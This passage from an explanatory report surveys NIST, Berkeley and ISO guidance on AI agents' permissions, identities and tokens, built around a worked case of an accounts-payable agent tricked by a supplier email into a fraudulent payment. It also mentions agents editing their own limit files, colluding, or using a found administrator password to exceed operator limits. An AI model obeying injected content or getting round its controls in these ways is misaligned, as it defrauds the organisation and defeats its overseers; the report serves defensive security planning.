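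On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework. The draft keeps the four functions. Version 1.0 is still the only finished edition, so the subcategory numbers above are the ones to cite for now.

The revision had both political and technical origins. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST's March presentation lists this among the agency's tasks. These deletions do not affect the subcategories in the table.

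A profile would be the natural place for more specific advice on agents. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026, but it has not published one for agents. Early in 2026 CAISI invited comments on the security of agents and received about 400 submissions. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests, which include a profile or control overlay specific to agents, a layer of fixed rules to enforce policy, and agent identities with limited credentials. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that federal definitions of a security incident fit poorly when an authorized agent does the harm, as in the supplier fraud.

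In February 2026, without waiting for NIST, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its own *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues. The profile extends the AI RMF but has no official status. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the researchers argue that methods centred on a single model cannot deal adequately with systems that make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals.

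On permissions, the Berkeley profile adds levels of autonomy, role-based permissions and least privilege. Role-based permissions attach access to a job rather than to an individual account. The accounts-payable company might define an "invoice reader" role that can look up invoices but not pay them, and give that role to any agent that reads scanned documents. Levels of autonomy would let the company set stricter access rules for an agent that plans its own work than for one that follows a fixed sequence. OWASP's least agency has no unit an auditor can check, and levels partly solve that problem, although somebody still has to decide which level an agent belongs to.

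Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) agrees with the Berkeley group about risks such as agents subverting oversight or colluding, but argues that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". A safeguard that depends on an agent's cooperation gives little protection if that agent may try to evade oversight.

This objection is serious for a coding agent with administrator rights, which might edit the file that defines its own limits, but much less serious for the $5,000 threshold, which the accounting system enforces and the accounts-payable agent cannot change. A company that adopts the Berkeley profile should therefore check whether the agent has write access to each control.

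### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations of all kinds use to plan their security. Version 2.0 of the framework has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Like the AI RMF, it describes outcomes, but some of them deal much more directly with access control. Under Protect, one outcome (PR.AA-05) is that the organisation defines permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and builds in least privilege and separation of duties.

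Megas and colleagues add AI considerations to the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes in three areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI to protect the organisation ("Defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). They intend the profile to help organisations prioritise outcomes, not to replace existing frameworks.

The privacy-law blog Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* quotes two passages that bear on agents' access. In the first, the inventory of software and systems covers models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with "their integrations and permissions". This inventory is better than the one in Govern 1.6 because it would include the accounts-payable agent's mail key and show that the key allows sending and deleting. In the second, the organisation defines in advance the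 conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy while responding to a risk. For the accounts-payable agent, a sensible condition might be three changes of bank details in a day, after which the agent could draft payments but not release them.

Inside Privacy places both passages under "Defend", so they are about AI that helps with security work. Such an agent may need permission to disconnect computers or suspend accounts, and those permissions are themselves a risk. The advice applies equally to the accounts-payable agent, but a reader who checks only the "Secure" column could miss it.

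The document is a preliminary draft, which NIST issues to test its direction before writing a first full draft. NIST now calls it the Cyber SI Profile on the project page, which lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The project team held three online working sessions in April and May 2026, one of them on extending the technical content.

### Access enforcement and least privilege in SP 800-53

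SP 800-53 is much more specific. It has 20 families of controls, and the access control family has the prefix AC. Each control consists of a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains the requirement without adding to it. Many controls also have enhancements, which are optional additions numbered in brackets.

A companion document, SP 800-53B, sorts the controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The impact level depends on how much harm a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The harm would be serious at moderate impact and severe or catastrophic at high impact.

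AC-3, Access Enforcement, requires a system to enforce approved access in line with the organisation's policies. AC-6, Least Privilege, requires the organisation to allow users, and processes acting on behalf of users, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. AC-3 is in all three baselines, and AC-6 is in the moderate and high ones. Neither control makes an exception for software that contains a language model. A federal agency that adds an agent to a moderate-impact system therefore has to apply both controls to the agent, even though NIST has not finished its guidance on agents.

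The accounts-payable agent would pass AC-3, because the accounting system enforces the agent's scopes. But the protection AC-3 gives depends on the quality of the policy, and the company had approved a scope that covers bank details.

The agent would fail AC-6 on two counts, because its work does not require it to edit bank details or to send and delete mail. A careful assessor would find both faults, but a less careful one might accept the `suppliers.edit` scope because the agent does edit supplier records. In practice, the result depends on how finely the assessor divides the task.

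Even a good application of AC-6 would leave the problem of combined permissions, because paying invoices really is the agent's job. Three other parts of the catalogue deal with that more directly:

- AC-5, Separation of Duties, requires the organisation to identify duties that different individuals should perform, and to set access accordingly. It is in the moderate baseline. NIST wrote it with people in mind, but a company could apply it by giving supplier changes and payments to two agents with separate credentials.
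- AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, requires two people to approve certain actions before the system carries them out. It is in none of the three baselines, so an organisation has to choose it.
- AC-6(8), Privilege Levels for Code Execution, prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than the user who runs it. NIST's concern here is that users could gain access indirectly through a powerful program, as the Tymshare user did through Hardy's compiler. This enhancement is also outside the baselines.

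AC-6(8) would help a company whose staff give instructions to a shared agent with administrator access. It would do less against the fraudulent email, because the "user" in that case is a clerk who is authorized to do everything the agent did, while the attacker steering the agent had no account.

The moderate baseline also includes enhancements to AC-6 that require organizations to restrict and log the use of "privileged functions". NIST mainly uses this term for security work, such as creating accounts or managing encryption keys. A $4,800 payment is an ordinary business transaction in this sense, even though it carries a risk of theft, so the company would need its own rule for logging it.

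### How the overlays adapt the catalogue

An organisation that wants to secure an AI system with SP 800-53 has to choose among more than a thousand controls and enhancements and work out how each one it chooses applies to a model. With its overlays, NIST would do much of this selection and interpretation in advance. NIST (2025) introduced the overlay project, now called COSIS, in a concept paper in August 2025.

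The project covers five use cases:

1. adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
2. using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from data
3. using a single agent
4. using several agents together
5. security controls for the developers of AI systems.

NIST has shown its method in most detail for predictive AI. For a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) prepared an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay with two example systems. One analyses sensor readings to predict when machines will fail, and orders maintenance. The other screens job applicants' CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed.

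NIST begins with a published taxonomy of attacks on AI, in which each type of attack has an identifier, and maps the attacks and their remedies to controls in SP 800-53. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to the use case, which can mean changing a control's requirement, suggesting values for its blanks or adding to its discussion.

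NIST assumes throughout the series that the organisation has a cybersecurity programme, runs a moderate-impact AI system and has put the moderate baseline in place. The overlays can therefore be short and cover only what AI changes. But the moderate baseline has more than 200 controls and enhancements, and a private company with an accounts-payable agent may never have read it. Such a company could follow an overlay closely and still lack the ordinary protections that the overlay leaves to the baseline, including AC-5. NIST said it would revisit this assumption and asked reviewers for alternatives.

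### The draft entry for least privilege

The January outline's worked entry for AC-6 lists the control in the moderate baseline and states that it applies continuously throughout the system's life. It also notes that access control for an AI system may be part of the organisation's wider arrangements for identities and credentials. For instance, the accounts-payable company could manage `ap-agent` in the same login system as its staff.

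The entry leaves the AC-6 requirement unchanged and adds a new discussion. In it, NIST advises organisations to identify the minimum access that users, services, models and data pipelines need. It states that least privilege applies to people and to non-human identities, such as AI agents. Organisations should consider giving a unique identity to each training pipeline, to the service that runs the model and to the agents that monitor it. They should also restrict service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects that people and software will need different access as the system moves from training to use.

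The discussion of AC-6 mentions AI agents, which makes clear that the control covers them. But the discussion only explains the requirement, so the mention gives an assessor nothing new to test. Ten of the outline's 11 sample entries likewise add only discussion. The other, on vulnerability scanning, also suggests when to scan, such as after a significant change to the model.

The entry is mainly about protecting the model from people and other software. Its stated purpose is to make the model available only to authorized individuals. The two attacks it cites are forms of poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Restricting access to the training files is a good defence against this. With an agent, the greater worry is usually what the model can reach once an attacker has fooled it. Least privilege still applies, but the useful details would be which tools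 and fields the agent can access, how much money it can spend, and how long its permissions last.

In another sample entry, on unauthorized commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software already detects SQL injection. This is sensible for sensor readings, which should contain little besides numbers, but it doesn't carry over well to agents. An email to the accounts-payable agent and the attacker's instruction are both ordinary prose, so the comparison with SQL injection fails, as David C argued.

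The outline also lists nearly 50 further controls that NIST might include, among them AC-3, event logging, process isolation and fail-safe procedures. Another would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A maintenance system can probably do this, but the accounts-payable agent cannot, because the attack came from a real supplier's mailbox.

### What the agent overlay is meant to cover

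NIST plans to combine the third and fourth use cases in one volume, NISTIR 8605D, *Using Agentic AI: Single Agent and Multi-Agent*. It plans to release this volume last, after those on predictive AI, generative AI and developers. NIST's project page describes all the overlays as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. NIST has not published a list of controls for the agent volume, so its requirements for an agent's permissions are not yet known.

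NIST says that organisations with several types of AI can combine overlays. The accounts-payable agent would probably need two, because it contains a language model and also acts through tools. If the company adds its invoice-scanning agent, the multi-agent material would apply too. The overlay would then have to address questions that the predictive sample does not cover, such as whether one agent may hand its token to another.

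The overlays' stated source is the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, *NIST AI 100-2e2025*. The agent volume will be easier to write if that taxonomy describes attacks on agents well. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, it covers the security of agents and prompt injection, both direct and through outside content. It pairs each category of attack with remedies and assesses their limits.

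A draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, appeared on November 9, 2026 as SP 2400-102. NIST (2026) said in its announcement that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and their remedies, and that it adds a separate index of such attacks. Co-author Apostol Vassilev also reviewed OWASP's list for agents. Comments are open until December 18.

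A taxonomy gives attacks shared names but does not set permissions. It will affect agents' access through the overlays, if NIST uses the same method as for predictive AI. NIST might, for example, map the entry for instructions hidden in outside content to AC-3, AC-5 and AC-6. It would then have to specify what each control means for an agent that reads the content and can also spend money.

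## What is NIST developing for the identity and authorization of agents?

Control overlays help an organisation choose safeguards, but its engineers still have to build a login system that can tell `ap-agent` apart from the finance clerk. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) works on such practical problems by building example systems from commercial products in a laboratory and publishing guides to building them. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed that the centre do the same for agents. Their concept paper is a plan with a long list of questions, and its main idea is to apply existing identity standards.

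### The February concept paper

The proposed project has five areas of interest:

- identification, so that access systems can distinguish agents from people and control how freely each agent acts
- authorization, meaning how an organisation grants rights to agents and enforces them
- access delegation, which links an agent to a particular user so that somebody remains accountable
- logging and transparency, which link each action to the agent that took it
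- tracking data flows, so that a decision about an action can take account of where the agent's instructions and data came from.

The first four could all have worked perfectly without preventing the supplier fraud. Data tracking comes closer to addressing it, because a payment system could reject the new account number if tracking showed that it came from an outside email. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so it is hard to tell which email influenced which action.

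Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions about authorization. They ask how an organisation can establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action or convey what it intends. They also ask how systems should handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and how they can tie a human approval to both the person and the agent.

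They also ask whether access policies can change as an agent gains new tools, using combined data as an example. Suppose the accounts-payable agent gets access to supplier contracts as well as invoices. A clerk asks why one supplier costs more than another, and the agent's answer reveals a confidential discount. The agent was allowed to read each document, but the clerk may not have been allowed to know about the discount. Ordinary permissions cover only the separate documents, so somebody has to decide how sensitive the combination is.

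The paper suggests three uses for the demonstration, all inside an organisation. In the first, agents help staff with everyday work such as managing calendars and drafting policy documents. In the second, agents analyse security information and recommend or take action, which is riskier because the data are sensitive. In the third, agents help to write and deploy software. The accounts-payable agent fits best in the first group, although it can do more damage than a calendar assistant.

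Booth and colleagues leave out external agents from untrusted sources, such as a supplier's agent that contacts the company about an unpaid invoice. They might cover public-facing agents and those of private individuals later. The exclusion depends on who runs the agent, so a hostile email to the company's own agent is still in scope. Booth and colleagues ask which controls prevent prompt injection and which limit the damage afterwards.

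The project also excludes systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use in answering a question. This limits it to software that can act, but a retrieval system can still reveal a confidential discount to a clerk who isn't authorized to see it.

### The standards NIST proposes to reuse

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent's software a consistent way to discover what a tool does and call it, so a supplier-records tool built for MCP could work with agents from several vendors. MCP relies on other standards, mainly OAuth, for login and permissions.

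OAuth handles authorization through access tokens, which the accounts-payable agent already uses. MCP follows OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. The draft drops one form of credential sharing that OAuth 2.0 allowed, in which a program collected the user's password and passed it to the login server.

OpenID Connect adds authentication to OAuth. After a login, the server issues an identity token, a signed statement of who logged in and when. The agent's software can then identify the clerk giving it instructions before requesting access on that clerk's behalf.

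SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, identifies running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When the accounts-payable agent starts, SPIRE compares facts about it, such as its machine and the software package it came from, with what an administrator registered. If this check, called attestation, succeeds, SPIRE issues a short-lived cryptographic credential and keeps renewing it. Nobody has to store a permanent secret in a configuration file, so SPIFFE could replace the agent's mail key if the mail service accepted such credentials. SPIFFE would not detect that an email had manipulated the model, because the same program would still be running on the same machine.

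SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems. A company could use it to remove `ap-agent` everywhere on the day it retires the agent. SCIM does not authenticate or authorize anyone, and a key that one service issued separately might still work after the account is removed.

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is a way of expressing access policy. An administrator arranges users, resources and their attributes in a graph, and the connections between them determine who may do what. Events can change the graph, so an edit to a supplier's bank details could move that supplier into a "recently changed" group that agents may not pay. Booth and colleagues consider NGAC suitable for agents because it updates in response to events and has built-in support for delegation. It is probably the least widely used standard on their list,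 which matters for a project that depends on commercial products.

NIST also plans to apply three of its own publications, on digital identity, zero trust and token protection. Zero trust means checking every request, including those from inside the company's network. All three publications are final. NIST completed the one on tokens on September 15 (NIST, 2026), and Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, describes it as joint guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers forged, stolen and misused tokens in cloud services, whether people or software hold them.

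### The public response

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk for November 10, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has posted a summary of the comments to the project's online resource hub. It now takes feedback continuously, though it still describes the project as potential.

Respondents disagreed about how much agents should depend on people. 1Password, a password-manager company, wants systems to issue agents' identities automatically. An agent's access would depend on the latest attestation, which provides fresh evidence about the program, instead of a standing permission. 1Password argues that this would let agents work more securely without people in the loop. It also wants NIST to require zero trust.

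Persona (2026), an identity-verification company, instead recommended in its comments to NIST that a verified person or organisation sponsor every agent. Both companies favour something close to what they sell. Their proposals can be combined, since the accounts-payable company could sponsor `ap-agent` once and let software renew its credentials. Combining them would be harder when the agent gained a new tool, because software can confirm that the new version is the one an administrator registered, but only the sponsor can decide whether the agent should have the tool.

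Persona also wants industry, governments and standards bodies to agree on shared evaluation scenarios before they back particular protocols. The concept paper starts with the protocols. Agreeing on scenarios first would let everyone know what counts as success before they become attached to a solution. But companies are deploying agents now, and NIST's engineers cannot build a demonstration without choosing some protocols to try.

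SpruceID (2026), a digital-identity company, instead proposes giving identity and capabilities to the environment in which an agent runs, along with its storage, computing power and network access. A company using the agent could then review its work at the boundary of that environment, without the friction that SpruceID sees in approving each interaction through OAuth. This would suit an agent that drafts reports from a fixed set of files, but it would help less with payments, because the money leaves the environment.

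Other respondents want a broader project. *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (The Box Commons, 2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without a verified record of safe behaviour. It proposes a fourth use case, linked to insurance, in which an agent needs a behavioural safety certificate before working in sensitive settings. This is reasonable, since `ap-agent` could prove its identity throughout the fraud. But a certificate can only record how the agent behaved in tests, and an attacker can choose an email unlike any in those tests. A submission from astral100 (2026) accepts the focus on enterprises but asks NIST to add decentralized identifiers, which work without a central issuer and would suit agents on open networks.

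NIST has so far stayed close to its original plan. In its August post, which draws on the comments, NIST treats established identity standards as the foundation for agents and regards consumer agents as a harder problem to address later.

### Five bad practices

According to the August post, agents are reviving five habits that security specialists have spent decades trying to break. The first is sharing credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. An employer can arrange this for its own agents, but a bank has little control over the agent a customer uses and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is at an early stage of exploring credentials for agents that would be bound to a user's identity.

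They warn that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. A commenter from Atsign, which makes a competing identity system, adds that each bad habit was the fastest way "to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon".

The second bad practice is using long-lived keys, such as the accounts-payable agent's mail key. An API key does not prove who is calling, and it usually gives access to a whole service. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that companies often run short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials should be just as short-lived. If an agent runs for five minutes with a permanent key, anyone who finds the key later can still use it.

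The third, overly broad access, can remain even after a company replaces every API key with OAuth, because the company can still grant scopes as wide as `suppliers.edit`. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend just-in-time access, which an agent receives when it needs it and loses afterwards. They also mention AuthZEN, a standard way for an application to request an access decision from a separate policy service. The accounting system could use it to check whether a particular payment is allowed, and the company could keep the rule in one place for all its agents.

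Running agents under local user accounts risks impersonation and weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot later deny it. It also makes it hard for a company to keep a central register of its agents. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that developers will keep doing this because it is convenient. They suggest using a sandbox or a hardened harness, the software around the model that runs its tools.

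### Approval fatigue

The fifth bad practice is relying too much on human approval. If the accounts-payable agent handled 60 invoices a day and asked the clerk for permission at four steps per invoice, the clerk would get 240 requests a day and would soon approve them by reflex.

The log would then record that the clerk had approved a fraudulent payment, even though the clerk had not really considered it. Fisher and Galluzzo write that reflexive approval undermines the accountability it was supposed to provide. An organisation that counts approvals as evidence of oversight may therefore overestimate how much oversight it has.

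Approval requests can also be used to obtain secrets. MCP has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user in the middle of a task. It is useful when the agent needs to know which of two invoices the clerk meant, but it could also be used to request the clerk's password, which would let the agent impersonate the clerk. The MCP specification warns developers not to use elicitation for sensitive information.

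One remedy in the post is the "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves in advance. The clerk might approve a plan to read new invoices, match them to orders and pay the accounts already on record. The agent would need to ask only before departing from the plan, for example by changing a supplier's bank details. The clerk would get fewer requests, and each would deserve more attention. But the clerk has to approve the plan before the agent reads any supplier email, because otherwise an attacker can use an email to add a step to the plan.

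Some of the post's readers doubted that identity standards are the right foundation. A commenter from the company Hushmesh argued that an agent inherits its owner's whole trust boundary, including infrastructure, staff and key management. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation relies on all the others' arrangements, and Hushmesh wants a new architecture in which those arrangements can be verified. Another commenter wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does" with them. That fits the supplier fraud, where the permission covered any payment up to $5,000, but it is less true of a permission to make one particular payment.

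In October, NIST followed its post on bad habits with one on design, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in the series. Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy.

### A delegated payment, step by step

The accounts-payable agent currently sends the accounting system the same hour-long token for everything it does. In a better design, an agent that had to pay $4,800 for invoice 1047 would exchange the clerk-approved token for one that covers only that payment.

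1. The agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key where the model cannot read it.
2. The software asks the authorization server for a new token. It sends the existing token, proof that it is `ap-agent`, a description of the payment and a message signed with the private key.
3. The server checks that `ap-agent` may act for this clerk and that company policy allows the payment. It then issues the new token.
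4. The software sends the new token to the accounting system, along with a fresh signed message.
5. The accounting system verifies both, compares the request with the payment described in the token, and releases the money.
6. For its internal work, the accounting system obtains another short-lived token, which it passes to the ledger and the bank connection.

The token from step 3 contains these fields, among others:

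| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The finance clerk | Names the user |
| `act` | `ap-agent` | Names the agent acting for the user |
| `aud` | The accounting system | Other systems should reject the token |
| `authorization_details` | Pay $4,800 for invoice 1047 to the account ending 6021 | Limits the token to one payment |
| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | Ties the token to the holder of the private key |
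| `exp` | Two minutes after issue | Sets the expiry time |

The exchange in steps 2 and 3 uses OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. If the agent later passed work to an invoice-scanning agent, the server could issue a still narrower token that lists the scanner as the current actor and `ap-agent` as the previous one. But under the specification, the receiving system must base its decision on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The record of earlier actors can therefore help an investigation, but it cannot by itself support a rule such as "refuse payments that passed through the scanner". Following OWASP's advice to consider which agents have handled a task requires some other mechanism.

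The description of the payment follows Rich Authorization Requests (RAR). An ordinary scope is a fixed label, such as `payments.release`, while RAR lets a program send structured details, such as an amount and an account. RAR defines the general format but leaves most of the contents to whoever designs the service, so the company's developers would have to define what a payment description includes. They would also have to write the code that compares the description with the actual request, because the details would have no effect without that comparison.

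The signed messages follow Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). Each one covers the request's type and destination address, the time and a unique identifier. In step 4 it also covers a fingerprint of the token. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the next message without the private key. DPoP does not sign the body of the request, so detecting a changed amount depends on the payment description. DPoP also does not protect against a fooled model, because the agent's own software will sign any payment the agent initiates.

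Step 6 uses Transaction Tokens. Several services inside the accounting system may have to act on a request, and each needs information about who started it and what they authorized. Passing along the original token would expose it to more software. A Transaction Token carries this information in signed form, so the bank connection can check that this is still the $4,800 payment for invoice 1047. NIST sees these tokens as a way to ensure that authority shrinks as people and agents pass it along.

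A stolen token would be nearly useless under this design, and the log would name both the clerk and the agent. To stop the supplier fraud, the server must also compare the account number in step 2 with a source that the agent cannot change, such as bank details that a member of staff has confirmed by phone. Without that check, the server will issue a valid token for paying the attacker if the software copies the number from the supplier's record after the fooled agent has edited that record. The accounting system must also stop accepting the old hour-long token for payments, or the agent could skip the exchange.

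The IETF has finished three of these specifications, publishing Token Exchange in 2020 and RAR and DPoP in 2023. Transaction Tokens are newer, and in August NIST still described them as work "looking at ways" to carry authorization along a chain. NIST described two other specifications as emerging. WIMSE is for identifying programs across several systems, and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant helps a program that has a user's login from one application get access to another.

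The products a company owns may not support a specification even after it is finished. In response to a separate NIST request for information on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, warned of a mismatch between the fine-grained decisions that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. The token above also has room for only one user, while South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes agents that act for several users at once among its use cases. A payment run on behalf of three clerks would need three tokens or a different arrangement.

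### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The identity project is part of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, shortly after the concept paper. CAISI, the NIST centre that also tests models, coordinates the initiative's work in three areas. First, NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps that industry standards should fill. Second, it tries to remove barriers to protocols that let agents work together, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects. Third, NIST researches how agents authenticate themselves and how to evaluate their security. On the initiative's page, NIST invited people to comment on the concept paper, answer CAISI's request for information on agent security or join listening sessions for particular sectors.

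CAISI has since become CAISSI, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency and CISA. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents during training and evaluation. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. This definition excludes the supplier fraud, in which an attacker gave the instructions, but covers an agent that finds a forgotten administrator password and uses it to finish its task faster.

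The initiative's stated aims include agents that work together smoothly and US "dominance at the technological frontier". But NIST does not control most of the standards its identity project relies on, so Booth and colleagues plan to share their laboratory findings with the bodies that write them. The initiative also commits NIST to taking part in international standards work on agents.

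## What do the ISO standards on AI governance require?

ISO does its main work on AI in SC 42, a subcommittee it runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which IEC (2023) describes as the world's first management system standard for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

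The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so it covers both the accounts-payable company and the vendor of its agent. It requires each to have a working procedure for deciding on limits, recording them and checking the results, but it sets no technical limits itself.

### How the management system works

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, and other ISO management standards use the same clause numbers and titles.

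Clause 4 requires the company to define which activities and AI systems the management system covers. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 requires the company to set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its AI risks and plan how to treat them. The company must also assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. Clause 7 deals with resources, competent staff and documents.

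Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plan, monitor whether its controls work, and repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes. Clause 9 adds internal audits and regular reviews by top management. If the company breaches a requirement, clause 10 requires it to correct the problem, consider how to remove the cause, and check whether the correction worked.

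The scope a company sets under clause 4 is easy to overlook, but it determines what a certificate covers. A company could get a valid certificate from an outside body for a management system that covers its customer chatbot but not the accounts-payable agent that handles its payments.

### Choosing controls and writing the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls, none of them automatically compulsory. For the accounts-payable agent, the company would choose controls as follows.

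1. It assesses the agent's risks, such as an outsider's email causing a payment.
2. It decides how to treat each risk and which controls the treatment needs.
3. It compares those controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed any.
4. It adds controls of its own, or from other standards, where Annex A is not enough.
5. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the company has included and excluded.
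6. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

The process starts from the risks and uses Annex A as a cross-check, so the company has to add the controls it needs even when the annex omits them. For example, if the risk assessment shows that the agent must not change bank details, the company has to add that rule at step 4. But if the assessment overlooks that risk, the cross-check will not reveal it, because the annex contains no similar rule.

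Annex B gives guidance on implementing each of the 38 controls. A company's statement of applicability does not have to justify departures from this guidance, so an auditor has fewer grounds to hold the company to it.

### The controls closest to an agent's permissions

Nine controls in Annex A have some bearing on what an agent may do.

| Control | Requirement, in brief | For the accounts-payable agent |
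|---|---|---|
| A.3.2 AI roles and responsibilities | Define and allocate roles and responsibilities for AI | A named person decides what `ap-agent` may access |
| A.4.4 Tooling resources | Document the tooling that the AI system uses | The company could list the agent's five tools here |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define what the system needs in operation, at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Someone watches for unusual payments |
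| A.6.2.8 Recording of event logs | Decide when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use | The company logs the agent's work |
| A.9.2 Processes for responsible use | Define and document these processes | The company sets out who must approve the use of an agent |
| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Identify and document objectives to guide use | The company decides where it wants human oversight |
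| A.9.4 Intended use | Ensure that use matches the system's intended uses and documentation | Staff don't use the agent to negotiate contracts |
| A.10.2 Allocating responsibilities | Divide responsibilities among the organisation, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties | The company and the vendor agree who revokes credentials after a break-in |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Have a process to ensure that suppliers' products fit the organisation's approach to AI | The company checks which scopes the vendor's software requests |

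None of the 38 controls specifically governs access by an agent, and none governs people's access to an AI system. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition discusses permission to view or change something only once, in a passage about the management system's own documents.

Several of the nine are also weaker on permissions than their titles suggest. The guidance on tooling gives examples of what people use to build a model, such as algorithms, data-preparation tools and evaluation methods, so a company could follow it and never list the payment-release tool. The "required approvals" in the guidance on responsible use are for adopting an AI system, so a company could have them all without anyone approving any payments.

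The guidance suggests that event logs record when someone used the system, the data it worked on, and any outputs outside its intended range. It does not mention recording which user or agent acted, or with which credential, so a log that named only the clerk the agent was impersonating could meet the guidance. A check for out-of-range outputs might well have missed the supplier fraud, because the agent paid an open invoice for the invoiced amount.

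Under the guidance on operation, organisations should identify security threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (using a model's answers to recover information about its training data). The list is open-ended, so organisations can add prompt injection, but all three examples concern the model and its data. NIST's sample overlay for predictive AI has much the same emphasis.

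The guidance on A.9.3 is the most useful for AI agents. Under it, the organisation should decide at which stages it needs meaningful human oversight, which can include reviewers with authority to override the system. The organisation could also consider whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all, which is close to OWASP's principle of least agency.

### Where ISO puts its access rules

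ISO's rules on access are in its older series on information security. ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard like 42001, with its own Annex A and its own statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to apply the same controls. Both have current editions from 2022, and five of their controls matter most for an agent:

- 5.3, Segregation of duties, separates conflicting duties and areas of responsibility.
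- 5.15, Access control, requires rules for access to information and related assets, based on business and security needs.
- 5.16, Identity management, covers each identity from its creation to its removal.
- 5.18, Access rights, requires the organisation to grant, review, change and remove rights in line with its own access policy.
- 8.2, Privileged access rights, restricts the most powerful rights, such as those of administrators.

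This wording covers non-human identities fairly well. Control 5.16 applies to identities in general, and under the guidance in ISO 27002, non-human ones need a suitably separate approval process and independent, continuing oversight. The guidance on privileged access covers software components and services as well as people. A company therefore cannot exempt an account such as `ap-agent` from these controls on the grounds that no person logs in with it.

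The guidance also gives companies a reason not to let an agent impersonate an employee, for example by working under the clerk's login. An identity assigned to a person should belong to that person alone, so that the organisation can hold them accountable for actions taken under it.

But the 2022 editions were written for conventional software, such as a backup program with its own service account. The controls do not address agents that choose their own steps, require a token that names both the user and the agent, or specify how finely to divide access. The advice in 27002 to give people only what they need to know or use is a good reason to narrow `suppliers.edit`, but the company decides what the agent needs. A $4,800 payment is also unlikely to count as privileged access, and NIST's catalogue has the same problem.

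### Running the two systems together

An annex to 42001 recommends using it with 27001 when an organisation wants to treat security as thoroughly as AI, because an AI system also contains ordinary components and an organisation should manage security for the whole system at once. For the accounts-payable agent, those components include the login server, the accounting system and the configuration file that holds the mail key.

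Because the two standards share a clause structure, a company can use one schedule of internal audits and one management review for both, and the same outside auditors can examine both in a combined audit. The company still has to satisfy two sets of controls. The AI risk assessment might identify the danger that an email could influence a payment, and the security controls would then address it, for example by requiring separate identities for reading mail and releasing money.

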